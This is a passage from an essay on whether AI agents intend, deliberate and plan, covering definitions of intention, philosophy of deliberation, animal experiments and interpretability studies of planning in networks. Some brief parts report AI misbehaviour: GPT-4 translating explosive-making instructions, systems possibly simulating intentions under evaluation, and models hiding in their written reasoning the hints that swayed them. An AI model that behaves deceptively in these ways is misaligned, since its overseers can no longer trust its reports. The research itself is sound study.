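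Computer scientists used these ideas to build belief-desire-intention agents, programs that keep separate records of their beliefs, desires and intentions. Such a program updates its beliefs, considers which desires it could now act on, adopts some as intentions, looks up a plan for each and carries out the next step. The designer also has to decide how often the program should reconsider its intentions. In simulations in 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff found that agents that rarely reconsidered did better when the world changed slowly, while those that reconsidered more often did better when it changed fast.

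If a program's record of intentions really does represent its intentions, people can easily find out what the program intends by reading the record. Cano Córdoba (2025) points out in *Towards Responsible AI* that systems that learn from data have no such explicit record. Researchers have therefore tried to define intention in ways that they can apply to behaviour.

### A definition based on causes

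In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) based a definition of intention on the test of securing the outcome another way. An agent intended to cause an outcome by its action if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause that outcome too. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he could get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway. The definition distinguishes between the two bombers in the same way.

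The definition covers means as well as ends. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if the beans were sure to arrive anyway. An agent can also act for several outcomes together. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good and to reduce her taxes, and would keep the money if giving brought only one of these benefits. Under the full definition, she intends the smallest set of outcomes that would make keeping the money just as good if they were sure to happen anyway. That set does not include the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

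Applying this definition directly requires knowing what the agent believes and values. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version, which depends only on whether the agent changes its behaviour when someone intervenes to fix the outcome. They prove that the two versions agree for an agent that makes the best choice under every such intervention and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. Real systems meet these conditions only approximately, at best.

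Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural version of the definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin normally sits at the end of the level. One trained program kept running to the end even when researchers put the coin right in front of it, so by this definition it had not intended to get the coin. Another program, trained with coins in many places, went for the coin wherever it was. They also told GPT-4, a 2023 language model, to make a user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user said "banana", and kept hinting when the user said "apple".

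The definition worked less well in another exchange, in which GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or that the name shifted it from being helpful to avoiding harm. A control would help. If adding "my neighbour has heard of C-4" also led to a refusal, the change in its response would be no evidence about what GPT-4 had intended.

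Davidson's climber is a problem for the behavioural version too. If a second rope had taken his companion's weight, he would not have been frightened and his hands would have stayed steady. Because he would have behaved differently had the outcome already been secure, his slip counts as intended under this version. Ward and colleagues could reply that their definition covers only decisions, and a slip is not a decision. But then an observer must already know which of a system's movements or messages are decisions.

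### Measuring intention with probabilities

Cano Córdoba's thesis, which is partly about accountability for harm caused by autonomous systems, measures how strongly an agent's behaviour favours an outcome. For a given situation *s*, let P_max be the probability of the outcome if the agent did everything it could to bring it about, P_min the probability if it did everything it could to avoid it, and P_agent the probability given how it actually behaves. The measure has two parts:

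agency: σ(*s*) = P_max − P_min

intention quotient: ρ(*s*) = (P_agent − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Agency represents how much the agent can affect the outcome, and the quotient represents how far it uses that influence in the outcome's favour. Over a series of situations, the overall agency is the ordinary average of σ(*s*). The overall quotient gives more weight to situations where the agent had more influence:

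ρ = Σ σ(*s*)ρ(*s*) / Σ σ(*s*)

The judge then chooses thresholds. In the thesis's main example, if agency is at least 0.5, a quotient of at least 0.75 is evidence of intentional behaviour and a quotient of 0.25 or less is evidence of non-intentional behaviour. Any other result is inconclusive.

Suppose the travel agent booked a trip for under $1,900, and the question is whether it intended to stay within the budget. The judge should compare it only with ways of working that end in a complete booking, since an agent could otherwise avoid the outcome simply by booking nothing. With invented but reasonable probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

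| Situation | P_min | P_max | P_agent | Agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first flight search | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| After the cheapest flight sells out | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| With only the hotel left to choose | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

The average agency is 1.55/3, or about 0.52. The weighted quotient is (0.72 + 0.48 + 0.03)/1.55, or about 0.79. Both are above the thresholds, which is evidence that the agent intended to stay within budget. It chose the hotel carelessly, but that choice gets little weight because nearly any hotel would have fit the budget.

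The thesis defines commitment more strictly. From some point on, the quotient must stay above a threshold in every situation where the outcome is still open. Suppose the threshold is 0.75, and an outcome is open if its probability can still be above 5% and can still be below 95%. The travel agent then fails, because the budget is still open when the agent chooses the hotel. If "open" instead means above 20% and below 80%, the budget already counts as safe by then, and the agent passes. The verdict on commitment can therefore depend on a number that the judge picks.

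In the thesis's test, a simulated car hit a pedestrian on a wet road where a parked truck blocked the view. The quotient was 0.73 but the agency was only 0.18, so the result was inconclusive at that stage, even though Cano Córdoba had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The next step is to vary the surroundings, for example by making the road less slippery, and calculate again.

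The measure works less well for side effects. Both bombers make the children's deaths about as likely as they can, so both get a high quotient for killing them. Moving the school to another town would distinguish the bombers, because only Terror Bomber would then bomb that town. But the thesis's automatic methods keep only variations that still end in the outcome, so a human expert would have to suggest this variation.

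### Scoring a behavioural profile

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader test to help people decide how closely to supervise an AI system. Under their protocol, FIT-Eval, evaluators observe only behaviour and give a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** whether the system keeps to an objective despite distractions.
- **Foresight:** whether it anticipates the consequences of its actions.
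- **Volition:** whether it starts subtasks without being told to.
- **Temporal commitment:** whether it carries on through long or interrupted tasks.
- **Coherence:** whether its steps fit its ends and its explanations fit its actions.

The overall score is the plain average, which determines a level from 0 to 4. Level 3 starts at 3.0 and level 4 at 3.6. For a hypothetical assistant that drafts contracts and scores about 3.0, Chiappetta and Mahari suggest that a lawyer should approve the key clauses. They present the protocol as a proposal that still needs validation, and warn that a system might simulate intentions during evaluation.

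Averaging the five scores is questionable, because a system that scores 0 on temporal commitment and 4 on everything else gets 16/5 = 3.2 and reaches level 3. A score of 0 means that it abandons tasks immediately, so on Bratman's theory it can hardly have intentions for the future, however much it foresees. Requiring volition is also doubtful, since a soldier who does exactly what he is told still intends to do it. The top score for temporal commitment goes to systems that withstand even adversarial disruption. This may reward an agent for carrying on when, according to Cohen and Levesque, it should recognise that the goal has become impossible.

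Chiappetta and Mahari define intentionality as this behavioural profile, so on their definition the score measures it directly. That is reasonable for decisions about supervision, which depend on what the system is likely to do. But they don't follow the definition entirely. They reserve the lowest purpose score for systems with "no goal representation", which an evaluator can't check from behaviour alone. Cano Córdoba is more cautious and claims only to find evidence that an agent intends something.

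If an intention is instead a state that guides and limits later choices, a high score is only an outward sign of it. Block's lookup table could get full marks without such a state, and so could an agent that reconsiders everything at every step and keeps reaching the same answer. Nobody can build the table for a long, unpredictable task, and comparing an agent with fresh copies of itself can expose the constant reconsidering. If an agent passed that comparison, found new means after failures and turned down conflicting offers, that would be good evidence that its earlier choices were guiding its later ones. For Bratman, such guidance is most of what an intention is, though someone who thinks intentions must be conscious would still want to know whether the agent is conscious.

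## Testing for deliberation

The travel agent can commit to a Friday flight without considering another day. To deliberate, it would have to consider at least two options and choose one as a result. Philosophers have described deliberation in quite different ways, and a machine may fit one description without fitting the others.

### Aristotle, Hobbes and Taylor

Aristotle treats deliberation as reasoning from an end to the means. He says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that a doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. If several means would work, the doctor looks for the easiest and best, then asks how to bring that about, and so on until he reaches something he can do at once. If a step is impossible, for example because it requires money he cannot get, he gives up. O'Connell (2018), in *The Efficacy of the Good*, explains that for Aristotle such reasoning ends in an action rather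 than a belief. One premise contains a desired end and the other a possible means, and the conclusion is to pursue the end by that means.

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes describes deliberation as a less orderly process, in which a man's appetite for an action alternates with aversion, hope and fear as he thinks about its good and bad consequences. It ends when he either acts or decides that the action is impossible. Hobbes calls the last appetite or aversion before the action the will. Since animals also waver, he concludes that they deliberate too. His account is generous because it counts the process as deliberation even if the last appetite just happened to be last and did not win on its merits.

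Richard Taylor set out his account in "Deliberation and Foreknowledge" (1964) and repeated it in later editions of *Metaphysics*. Queensborough Community College's *Freedom and Determinism* lists four conditions from the 1992 edition:

1. I can deliberate only about my own behaviour.
2. I can deliberate only about the future.
3. I cannot deliberate about what I am going to do if I already know what it is.
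4. I cannot deliberate unless I believe that it is up to me what I do.

These conditions do not define deliberation. Taylor thought that it could not be defined, "or even described, without metaphors" (quoted in the University of Western Ontario's *Free will*). "Weighing" the options is one such metaphor.

Taylor used the conditions to argue against determinism, the view that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. *Taylor's Deliberation Argument* (Lee, 2004) gives this version of the argument. We cannot deliberate about an action if it is possible to know beforehand what we will do. If determinism is true, it is always possible to know this. But we do deliberate, so determinism is false.

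This goes further than Taylor's third condition allows. A waiter may know that a regular customer will order the soup while she is still reading the menu, but his knowledge does not stop her from deliberating. Only her own knowledge would, and perhaps not in every case. Taylor held that people can know what they are going to do only by inferring it or deciding it, and that either way they have nothing left to deliberate about. Hunt (1997), in *Two Problems with Knowing the Future*, objects that people also get beliefs about their future actions from fortune-tellers and tea leaves. A woman who believes a fortune-teller's prediction that she will move to Denver has neither decided to go nor inferred that she will, so Taylor's argument gives no reason to think she cannot deliberate about it.

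### Whether uncertainty is enough

The fourth condition is harder to meet. Taylor thought if I believe an action is up to me, I must believe that no earlier conditions beyond my control determine my choice. A common reply is that not knowing what I will choose is enough. Caruso (2020), in *On the Compatibility of Rational Deliberation and Determinism*, offers himself as an example. He believes in determinism, and one morning he picked a shirt after considering the weather and the people he might meet. While deciding, he was not certain which shirt he would pick, and nothing he took as settled ruled out any of the shirts.

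Peter van Inwagen's case of a man in a room with two doors shows that being uncertain what you will do is not enough for deliberation. The man believes that one of the doors cannot be opened, but he has no idea which. He can deliberate about which handle to try, but it seems that he cannot deliberate about which door to leave by. Caruso therefore adopts a further condition from Derk Pereboom: to deliberate, a person must believe that if they judged one option best, they would normally take it as a result. The man cannot believe this about leaving by either door, but a believer in determinism can believe it about choosing a shirt.

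Kapitan (1986), in *Deliberation and the Presumption of Open Alternatives*, had already made a similar point with a hiker at a fork in the path, who assumes that he would go left if he chose to and right if he chose to. But this assumption is not enough to make an option open either. Kapitan's Nadia would eat chocolate ice cream if she chose to, but she dislikes it and it gives her a rash, and she believes that this will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore not an open option for her. According to Hunt, Kapitan's solution is that an option is open to an agent when her own beliefs do not settle whether she will take it.

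In *Deliberating in the presence of manipulation*, Cohen imagines a woman who believes that whatever she does will be the result of someone else's deterministic manipulation. Cohen offers her as a counterexample to accounts like Pereboom's, and argues that an ordinary believer in determinism is in relevantly the same position. Caruso replies that the woman can deliberate rationally too. In *Pereboom’s Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism*, Widerker argues that Pereboom still cannot explain why deliberation is irrational in some cases and appropriate in others.

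These philosophers disagree about whether people who believe in determinism contradict themselves when they deliberate. A chess program presumably has no beliefs about determinism, so it cannot contradict itself in this way. The relevant questions for the program are whether anything in it functions like not yet knowing its move, and whether its move depends on its consideration of the options.

### A small tree

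Suppose a chess program is considering three moves and looks ahead only as far as the opponent's reply. It scores each resulting position in pawns, and a positive score is good for the program.

| Program's move | Opponent's replies, with scores | What the move is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Capture a pawn | Trap the knight (−3), or overlook the trap (+1) | −3 |
| Advance the rook | Trade rooks (+0.5), or retreat (+2) | +0.5 |
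| Withdraw the bishop | Win a pawn (−1), or another reply, not examined | At most −1 |

The program assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so each move is worth the lowest score in its row. It then plays the move with the highest worth:

max[min(−3, 1), min(0.5, 2), min(−1, ?)] = 0.5.

It therefore advances the rook. It doesn't need to score the other reply to the bishop move, because once one reply lowers that move's score to −1, the move can't beat advancing the rook.

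This fits Hobbes surprisingly well. The pawn capture ranks first while it is the only move with a score, and then the rook move replaces it. The program plays whichever move ranks first when the search ends, so it would have captured the pawn if its time had run out after the first row. Whether this is a succession of appetites depends on whether a score can be an appetite.

The search also has much of what Aristotle describes: an end, possible means to it, and a conclusion that is a move. It works forward from moves to results, whereas a traveller who has to catch a noon train works back from noon to the time she must leave home. This difference hardly seems to matter, because Aristotle's doctor also compares means by what they would achieve. A stricter follower of Aristotle would say that the program does not deliberate because it does not desire the end.

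Measured against Taylor's conditions, the program chooses only its own future moves, though it also has to consider the opponent's. Its code and the position already determine what it will play, but no part of the program records which move that is until the search has finished. It is less clear whether the program believes the move is up to it. Kapitan allows that a deliberator may take this for granted without being able to put it into words, and the program does treat each legal move as one it will play if that move scores best. Taylor would not have accepted this, because he held that nothing determined by earlier conditions is up to anyone.

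In *A Route to Intelligence*, Dennett (2024) argues that any finite deliberator must divide the states of its world in a way that introduces the idea of possibility. The program's list of legal moves is a simple division of this kind. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (1996) takes the intentional stance towards Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, though he calls its beliefs and desires "skeletal versions" of ours. He adds that cheating is literally unthinkable to such a machine.

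A tree search counts as deliberation on a functional criterion, though only over a very narrow range of options that a programmer has fixed. A program that plays stored opening moves or looks up an endgame in a table considers no alternatives, but a judge who sees only the board cannot tell it from a program that searches.

### The rat and the spoiled food

Psychologists have the same problem with a rat that presses a lever for food. It may press because it expects the food, or because seeing the lever triggers a habit that past rewards have strengthened. The habit would contain no information about what the reward was. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson separated these explanations in 1981 with a method called outcome devaluation:

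1. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind free, whatever they did.
2. They took the lever away and gave the rats an injection that made them ill after eating one of the two kinds. For some rats this was the lever food, and for others the free food. They repeated this until the rats refused that kind.
3. They put the lever back but disconnected it from the food, so that pressing brought nothing.
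4. They compared how often the two groups pressed.

The rats that had come to dislike the food they got from the lever pressed it less. Illness alone cannot explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also could not have learned during the test that pressing now brought food they disliked, because pressing brought nothing. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the food.

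The result depends on how much training the rats have had. Adams reported in 1982 that rats trained for 100 presses pressed less when the food lost its value, but rats trained for 500 presses carried on. The same movement can therefore start as a way of getting food and turn into a habit.

Butterfill describes a later version of the experiment, by Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, in which rats fell ill after drinking sugar solution and then had no contact with it until the test. At first they pressed the lever as vigorously as rats that still liked the solution, and they stopped only after encountering it again. Butterfill infers that the rats still wanted the sugar until they discovered their aversion. In this simplified account, the solution comes from the lever, so the rats might have stopped just because they learned that pressing now had a bad result. Balleine and Dickinson avoided this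 problem by letting rats taste the solution again away from the lever. The rats in the 1981 experiment had the same chance to discover their aversion, because they encountered the food several times while learning to avoid it.

None of this shows that a rat weighs options. It needs to know only that pressing brings pellets and that the pellets are bad, and it can act on that without comparing pressing with anything else. These two pieces of knowledge are close to Aristotle's pair of premises, one about an end and one about a means, but they don't require a search among different means.

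Experiments with rats provide more direct evidence of weighing options. Edward Tolman described rats that paused where a maze divided and looked back and forth before choosing a path. In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded from the brains of rats at such a point and found activity that represented places ahead of the animal, first along one path and then along the other. This looks a good deal like considering alternatives, though it does not establish that the activity determined which path the rat took.

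A judge can also use devaluation on software. Suppose a programmer changes a chess program's scoring so that knights are worth nothing. If the program searches, it will stop protecting its knights on the next move. A network trained under the old scoring to propose moves without searching will keep protecting them until somebody retrains it, much like the rat that had pressed 500 times.

### Whether the written reasoning makes the choice

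The travel agent might write: "Thursday's flight is $40 cheaper, but it means another hotel night at $90. Friday is better." This reads like deliberation on any of the three accounts, because the agent seems to reason about means, lean one way and then the other, and consider its own future action. But the model may have settled on Friday before it wrote anything, in which case the written reasoning did not produce the choice.

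A language model learns by predicting text, so its statement "I will book Friday" could be a forecast rather than a decision. *Prediction and Decision* (2026) points out that both give a person a view of her own future, but a prediction rests on evidence of what is likely and a decision rests on reasons for acting. To test which the agent is doing, a judge can tell it that systems like it usually book Thursday, and separately that Thursday's hotel has dropped its price. If the agent is deciding, only the news about the hotel should make much difference. Isaac Levi argues in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that assigning probabilities to one's own options plays no useful role in deliberating. The model does calculate a probability for every possible next piece of text, including "Thursday" and "Friday", but it uses these probabilities to produce the text, and they need not be beliefs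 about what it will do.

Researchers have tried to find out what a model's written reasoning does, mostly by interfering with it. They call the reasoning faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer.

One method is to plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favours one answer. When the hint made a model switch to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the rate as less than 20%, which is true of many individual tests but not of these averages. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes another study that found DeepSeek R1 and two other reasoning models much more faithful than models without reasoning training.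 That study used only hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

Leaving out the hint makes the reasoning incomplete, but the rest of it may still have influenced the answer. A juror who lists five pieces of evidence and does not mention that she liked a witness's manner may have been influenced by both the evidence and the manner.

Removing reasoning steps tests their influence on the answer more directly. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that on 486 medical questions, removing any one step changed the answer less than 2% of the time, and treats such reasoning as ornamental. But a good argument often contains more support than it needs. If six witnesses place a man in Dallas, leaving out any one of them will not change the verdict, even though the verdict depends on their combined testimony.

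Planting mistakes poses a similar difficulty, because a model may correct the mistake in a later step. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deals with this by corrupting one step, cutting off everything after it and checking whether the answer changes. But the original question is still in the model's input, so the model may work out the answer again from that.

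Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, intervene inside the network instead. Suppose a puzzle requires the model to write that Ann's manager is Bob, and then say where Ann's manager lives. They would replace the network's internal activity at the step that names Bob with activity that stands for Carol, and see whether the answer changes to Carol's city. In Qwen3-4B, a small model, 76.9% of the stated steps passed this kind of test, compared with 11.3% when the replacement was made at a random position. In the even smaller Qwen3-1.7B, 54.8% of the stated steps passed. They also found that tests that only edit the text tend to overestimate how much the reasoning matters.

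These results disagree less than they seem to, because how much the reasoning matters varies with the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research that found reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and a 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues in which models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Similarly, people need paper to multiply 4,718 by 396 but not to multiply 4 by 3, and if a teacher makes them show their working for 4 times 3, what they write won't be how they got 12. But harder questions do not always make a model rely more on its written reasoning. In Qwen3-1.7B, the share of reasoning steps that mattered fell from 68% in two-step puzzles to 30% in six-step puzzles.

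Nearly all of these experiments use questions with a correct answer. Working out a diagnosis is what Aristotle would call theoretical reasoning, because it ends in a judgement about how things are. The results therefore do not carry over directly to a choice between two flights. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test suited to choices, in which the experimenter changes the factor that the system gave as decisive and checks whether its choice changes as its reasoning implies. The travel agent said that the $90 hotel night outweighed the $40 saving, so if the night costs only $20, the agent should book Thursday.

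An agent could pass this test by comparing the prices silently and then writing an accurate account of what it did. It would still have deliberated, but not in the text. To find out whether the text affects the agent's choice, the judge can change the hotel's price to $20 in the written comparison and leave it at $90 in the search results. If the agent now books Thursday, the written comparison helped determine its choice. If it notices the discrepancy and keeps to Friday, it has gone back to the search results, so this result is little reason to think it was ignoring them.

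### People also invent reasons

It would be unfair to expect more of machines than of people. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers suggested that position might have influenced them, nearly all denied it.

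Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices without observing what caused them, drawing instead on common ideas about what would be a good reason. This is why an outsider's guess is often much the same as the person's own explanation. Psychologists call such invented explanations confabulation. A language model, which has learned from human explanations, could also confabulate.

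In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. People noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they explained why they had preferred the face they had in fact rejected.

Someone can deliberate about a choice and still confabulate when explaining it. A shopper may have felt all four pairs of stockings and compared them carefully without knowing that their position influenced her. Her explanation is poor evidence of what decided her choice, but it is not evidence that the choice was arbitrary.

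The shopper also gave her explanation after choosing, so it could not have affected her choice. A model writes its chain of thought before its answer and uses it as part of the input for that answer. Changing a step can therefore change the answer, just as changing a digit halfway through a sum on paper can change the total. The model's closest equivalent to the shopper's explanation is its reply when a user asks, after the flight is booked, why it chose Friday.

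## Looking inside a network for goals and plans

A language model might compare two fares without writing anything down, which leaves a judge no text to edit. The comparison would take place in the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers that changes at each stage of processing. Researchers can record every one of these numbers, but none of them comes with a label. To find out whether any of them stand for a goal or a plan, researchers usually take three steps:

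1. Name a variable that the network would need if the hypothesis were true, such as where the target is, what the next few steps are or how good an option is.
2. Train a probe to read it. The researchers run the network on many examples for which they know the variable's value, fit a simple classifier that predicts the value from the activity, and test the classifier on new examples.
3. Change the activity so that it stands for a different value, and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

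The last step is needed because a network can contain information that it does not use. A fuel gauge's needle is a good guide to how far a car can go, but pushing it to "full" will not take the car any further. The behaviour also has to change in the way the hypothesis predicts. If researchers edit a network's activity so that it represents the target on the right instead of the left, the network should turn right. If it starts bumping into walls instead, they may only have damaged it.

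Even a variable that carries information about the future may have nothing to do with planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of its later outputs, but the model doesn't need a plan to count in twos.

### A route through a puzzle

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, took all three steps with a network that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a grid, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to finish. The network learned by trial and error, without being given a search procedure or an explicit model of the puzzle. The researchers count a system as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences,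 and is influenced by them when it acts.

They chose two variables for each square of the grid: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each variable has five possible values, namely the four directions and "never". The probe gives each value *k* a score,

score_k = w_k · g,

where *g* is the network's activity at that square (32 numbers) and *w_k* is a list of 32 weights. The value with the highest score is the probe's answer. With only 160 weights, the probe could hardly solve the puzzle itself. Similar probes that received the board instead of the network's activity did far worse, so the network had already worked out much of the answer.

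The probe's outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one level, the network first marked a short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the player stand still for five moves at the start, the paths became more accurate. It is less certain that the network evaluates its routes, because the evidence is mainly a collection of examples like the abandoned short route.

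For the last step, the researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long route. They added the weights for "never" to the activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the first square of the long route. When they did this in the network's final layer, the player took the long route and solved the level 98.8% of the time. Random weights of similar size produced this result 27.8% of the time on average, with wide variation. In another 200 levels, the researchers tried to make the player push a box along the long route, and succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random weights. They had marked only the start of the long route, so the network had to work out the rest.

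### Look-ahead in a chess network

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that a chess network can look ahead internally even without a search program. Its moves therefore need not be habits like the rat's lever pressing. They studied the network from the chess program Leela Chess Zero without the program's usual search. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since these were the most likely to need look-ahead.

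In one puzzle, White gives up a knight on the square g6, a pawn takes it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, its activity for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. To test this, the researchers used activation patching, which replaces part of a network's activity with activity recorded on a different input. They changed one detail of the board so that a different move was best, ran the network on the altered board, and copied the activity for a single square into a run on the original board.

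Across the puzzles, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the square the researchers had altered, even the most sensitive one in each puzzle had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for one trained on a network with random weights.

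This is good evidence of look-ahead but not of deliberation, because Jenner and colleagues examined only the best line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how much it does so varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead. A network might therefore work out the right line and still play a different move.

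### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model writing a couplet could choose the last word of the second line in advance and write towards it, as a person might, or it could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic investigated this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" was already present at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. Because the middle of the line changed along with its last word, the model seems to have been writing towards the rhyme.

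The researchers also added activity for a chosen word at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. But Jacopin (2026) notes in *Planning or Improvisation?* that the researchers found activity for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either their tools missed it in the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan.

Hanna and Ameisen, whose definition draws on this work, count a model as planning silently only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it both to produce that word and to choose earlier words that suit it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". In several models from the Qwen-3 family, switching off the activity representing the coming word made a correct "an" less likely, and amplifying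 it often corrected a wrong "a". Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) succeeded consistently. When models from the same family wrote couplets, they often identified a rhyme early but seldom composed the line to lead up to it.

Maar and colleagues are more confident. They tested 23 models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters and concluded that all of them plan in this way. When they altered the activity at the end of the first line to resemble that of lines with another rhyme, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed. However, in most of these models the place where this worked was the last word of the first line. Making the activity at "sick" resemble the activity at "pain" gives the model a different word to rhyme with, so the rhyme would change even if the model didn't look for one until the end of its own line.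 The changes in the earlier words are better evidence of planning.

The line break is a more informative place to intervene. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well in the largest models of three families. They then replaced the activity there with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of the lines took the new rhyme, though this figure comes from only five pairs of poems. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost none did, because these models kept relying on the rhyme word itself rather than on the information the probes had found at the line break.

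Jacopin tried the same replacement in smaller models, and 11 of 1,260 lines used the other rhyme, compared with 4 when he changed nothing. When he added activity for a particular word at the line break, the new line began with that word in 703 of 720 cases and the rhyme stayed the same. He treats these results as limiting Anthropic's finding rather than refuting it. That is fair, since his models were far smaller and he had to identify the relevant activity by a different method. Evidently, two models can write equally good couplets even if only one of them plans the rhyme.

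### A language model in a maze

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, from February 2026, examines a language model with a larger goal than finding a rhyme. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, a text picture of a grid and told it to reach the square marked G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. They used 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and from open floors to dense mazes, and ran the model ten times on each.

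The model did well, but less so as the task got harder. On the smallest grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, meaning they lay on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on the largest. Rotating, reflecting or transposing a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This counts against some simple explanations, such as a general preference for moving down and to the right.

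Other grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. Without the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards it. The researchers suggest the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the moves might think the model had a second, weaker goal of collecting keys.

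The researchers then trained a probe on the model's activity at the end of the prompt, before the model began to reason. Given a square's coordinates, the probe classified the square as agent, goal, wall or open floor. It was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The resulting map was blurred, and the probe often labelled several squares near the goal as the goal. But its single best guess was on average less than two steps from the true location, even on the largest grids.

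After the model reasoned, the accuracy of the map decoded by the first probe fell from 75% to 60%, while another probe's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The model may need the map less once it has worked out which way to go. Before reasoning, the second probe predicted the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would do so in about 0.1%, but that is easy to beat, because a probe that could read only the first move and repeated it would be right whenever the route began with five moves in a straight line.

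To test whether the model used this information, the researchers replaced its activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else, so that a different move was correct. Replacing the activity in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer at once did, but only at the text describing the grid or immediately before the answer, and replacing all the activity in those places is close to giving the model a different grid or a different answer. The study therefore shows that researchers can read a rough map from the model's activity, but not that the model uses the map to choose its moves, a question the researchers leave open.

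The setting was also simple, because the model could see the whole grid. When it could see only part of the grid, GPT-OSS-20B kept backtracking and walking into known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model at the time, did the same.

### Judging moves against the agent's own map

If the goal is two squares to the right but the model's own map puts it above the model, moving up makes sense for reaching the goal, given the model's information. An observer will count the move as a mistake, and perhaps as evidence that the model isn't trying to reach the goal. Bennett's amended account of goals allows for this case, and a probe offers a way to check the model's information separately from its goal.

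The researchers therefore worked out the best moves on the map they had decoded and compared these with what the model did. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid were correct on the decoded map. The results varied with how many walls the grid contained:

| Walls | Model's moves correct on the true grid | Model's moves correct on the decoded map | Mistakes on the true grid that were correct on the map |
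|---|---|---|---|
| Few (density 0.2) | 94.5% | 89.1% | 88.4% |
| Moderate (density 0.6) | 87.3% | 80.3% | 49.6% |
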